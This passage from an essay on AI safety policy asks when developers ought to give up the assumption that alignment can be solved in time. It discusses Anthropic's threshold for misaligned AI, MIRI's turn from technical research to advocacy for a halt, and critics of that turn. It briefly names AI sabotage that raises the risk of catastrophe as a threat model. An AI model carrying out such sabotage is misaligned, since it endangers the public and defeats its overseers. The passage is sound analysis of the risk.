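| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Perplexity and the ability to monitor models | Not decided | Show adequate safeguards before going further | Not until someone sets the limits |

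Even the more definite commitments mostly depend on what AI can do. A more capable model makes an alignment failure more harmful, so it raises M, but it doesn't by itself show that alignment methods are failing. None of these policies states how many serious incidents, or what pattern of failed audits, would end reliance on the optimistic assumption, so they work more like signposts with a planned response.

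The part of Anthropic's policy closest to this question is its threshold for misaligned AI. The policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. At first, that argument may rely heavily on the systems not being capable enough. Like Wald's lower boundary, this gives developers something to prove before they settle on the assumption, but it has no number attached. The policy sets no upper boundary at which Anthropic would have to conclude that the methods don't work.

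Anthropic also seems unlikely to go much further alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the company would accept embedded outside evaluators even if no other developer did, but wanted its other proposals for slowing AI to apply across the industry. Amodei has proposed principles for legislation that could do this. A developer would also find a legal threshold harder to revise after seeing its own results.

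### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has publicly given up the optimistic assumption that technical research could solve alignment in time. This was a narrow assumption, since MIRI was never confident of success and never expected today's training methods to be enough. MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, was among the first groups to work on alignment. For years it studied the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions, hoping this would help people build safe AI.

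MIRI dropped this assumption in stages. In December 2020, it told its supporters that its leaders thought the research directions it had started in 2017 had largely failed. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was unlikely to solve alignment or even try very hard. In January 2024, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would take priority over technical research. MIRI's main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

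Bourgon gave two reasons. MIRI had come to think that alignment research was less likely to succeed unless governments gave it more time, which raises the probability that the assumption is false. The public reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also shown that people were more willing to discuss the danger than MIRI had expected. This reduces the loss from dropping the assumption, because advocacy now looked like a better use of the same people. Either change could move a planner across the K/(K + M) threshold, and together they help explain why MIRI changed course three years after admitting that its research had failed.

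MIRI didn't follow a published stopping rule, but it had some of the conditions that Simonson and Staw found helpful. Its leaders had always called the problem very hard, so admitting failure hurt their reputations less than if they had promised success. MIRI also had no product to withdraw. A company that earns billions from its models would find the same decision much harder.

Critics mostly disputed how much pessimism the evidence justified. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had developed methods of training AI from human feedback, agreed that AI could well cause a catastrophe but thought Yudkowsky was far too confident that it would. Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot from weaker systems, with help from AI, before they faced dangerous ones. Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that many of Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism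 applied poorly to modern machine learning.

The failure of MIRI's research is also weaker evidence about H0 than about MIRI's narrower assumption. Suppose its approach had an 80 percent chance of failing if other methods were going to work, and 95 percent if they were not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.19, and a planner who gave H1 a 20 percent probability should raise it only to 23 percent. MIRI could reasonably stop that research on this evidence, but the case for a worldwide halt has to rest mostly on other arguments.
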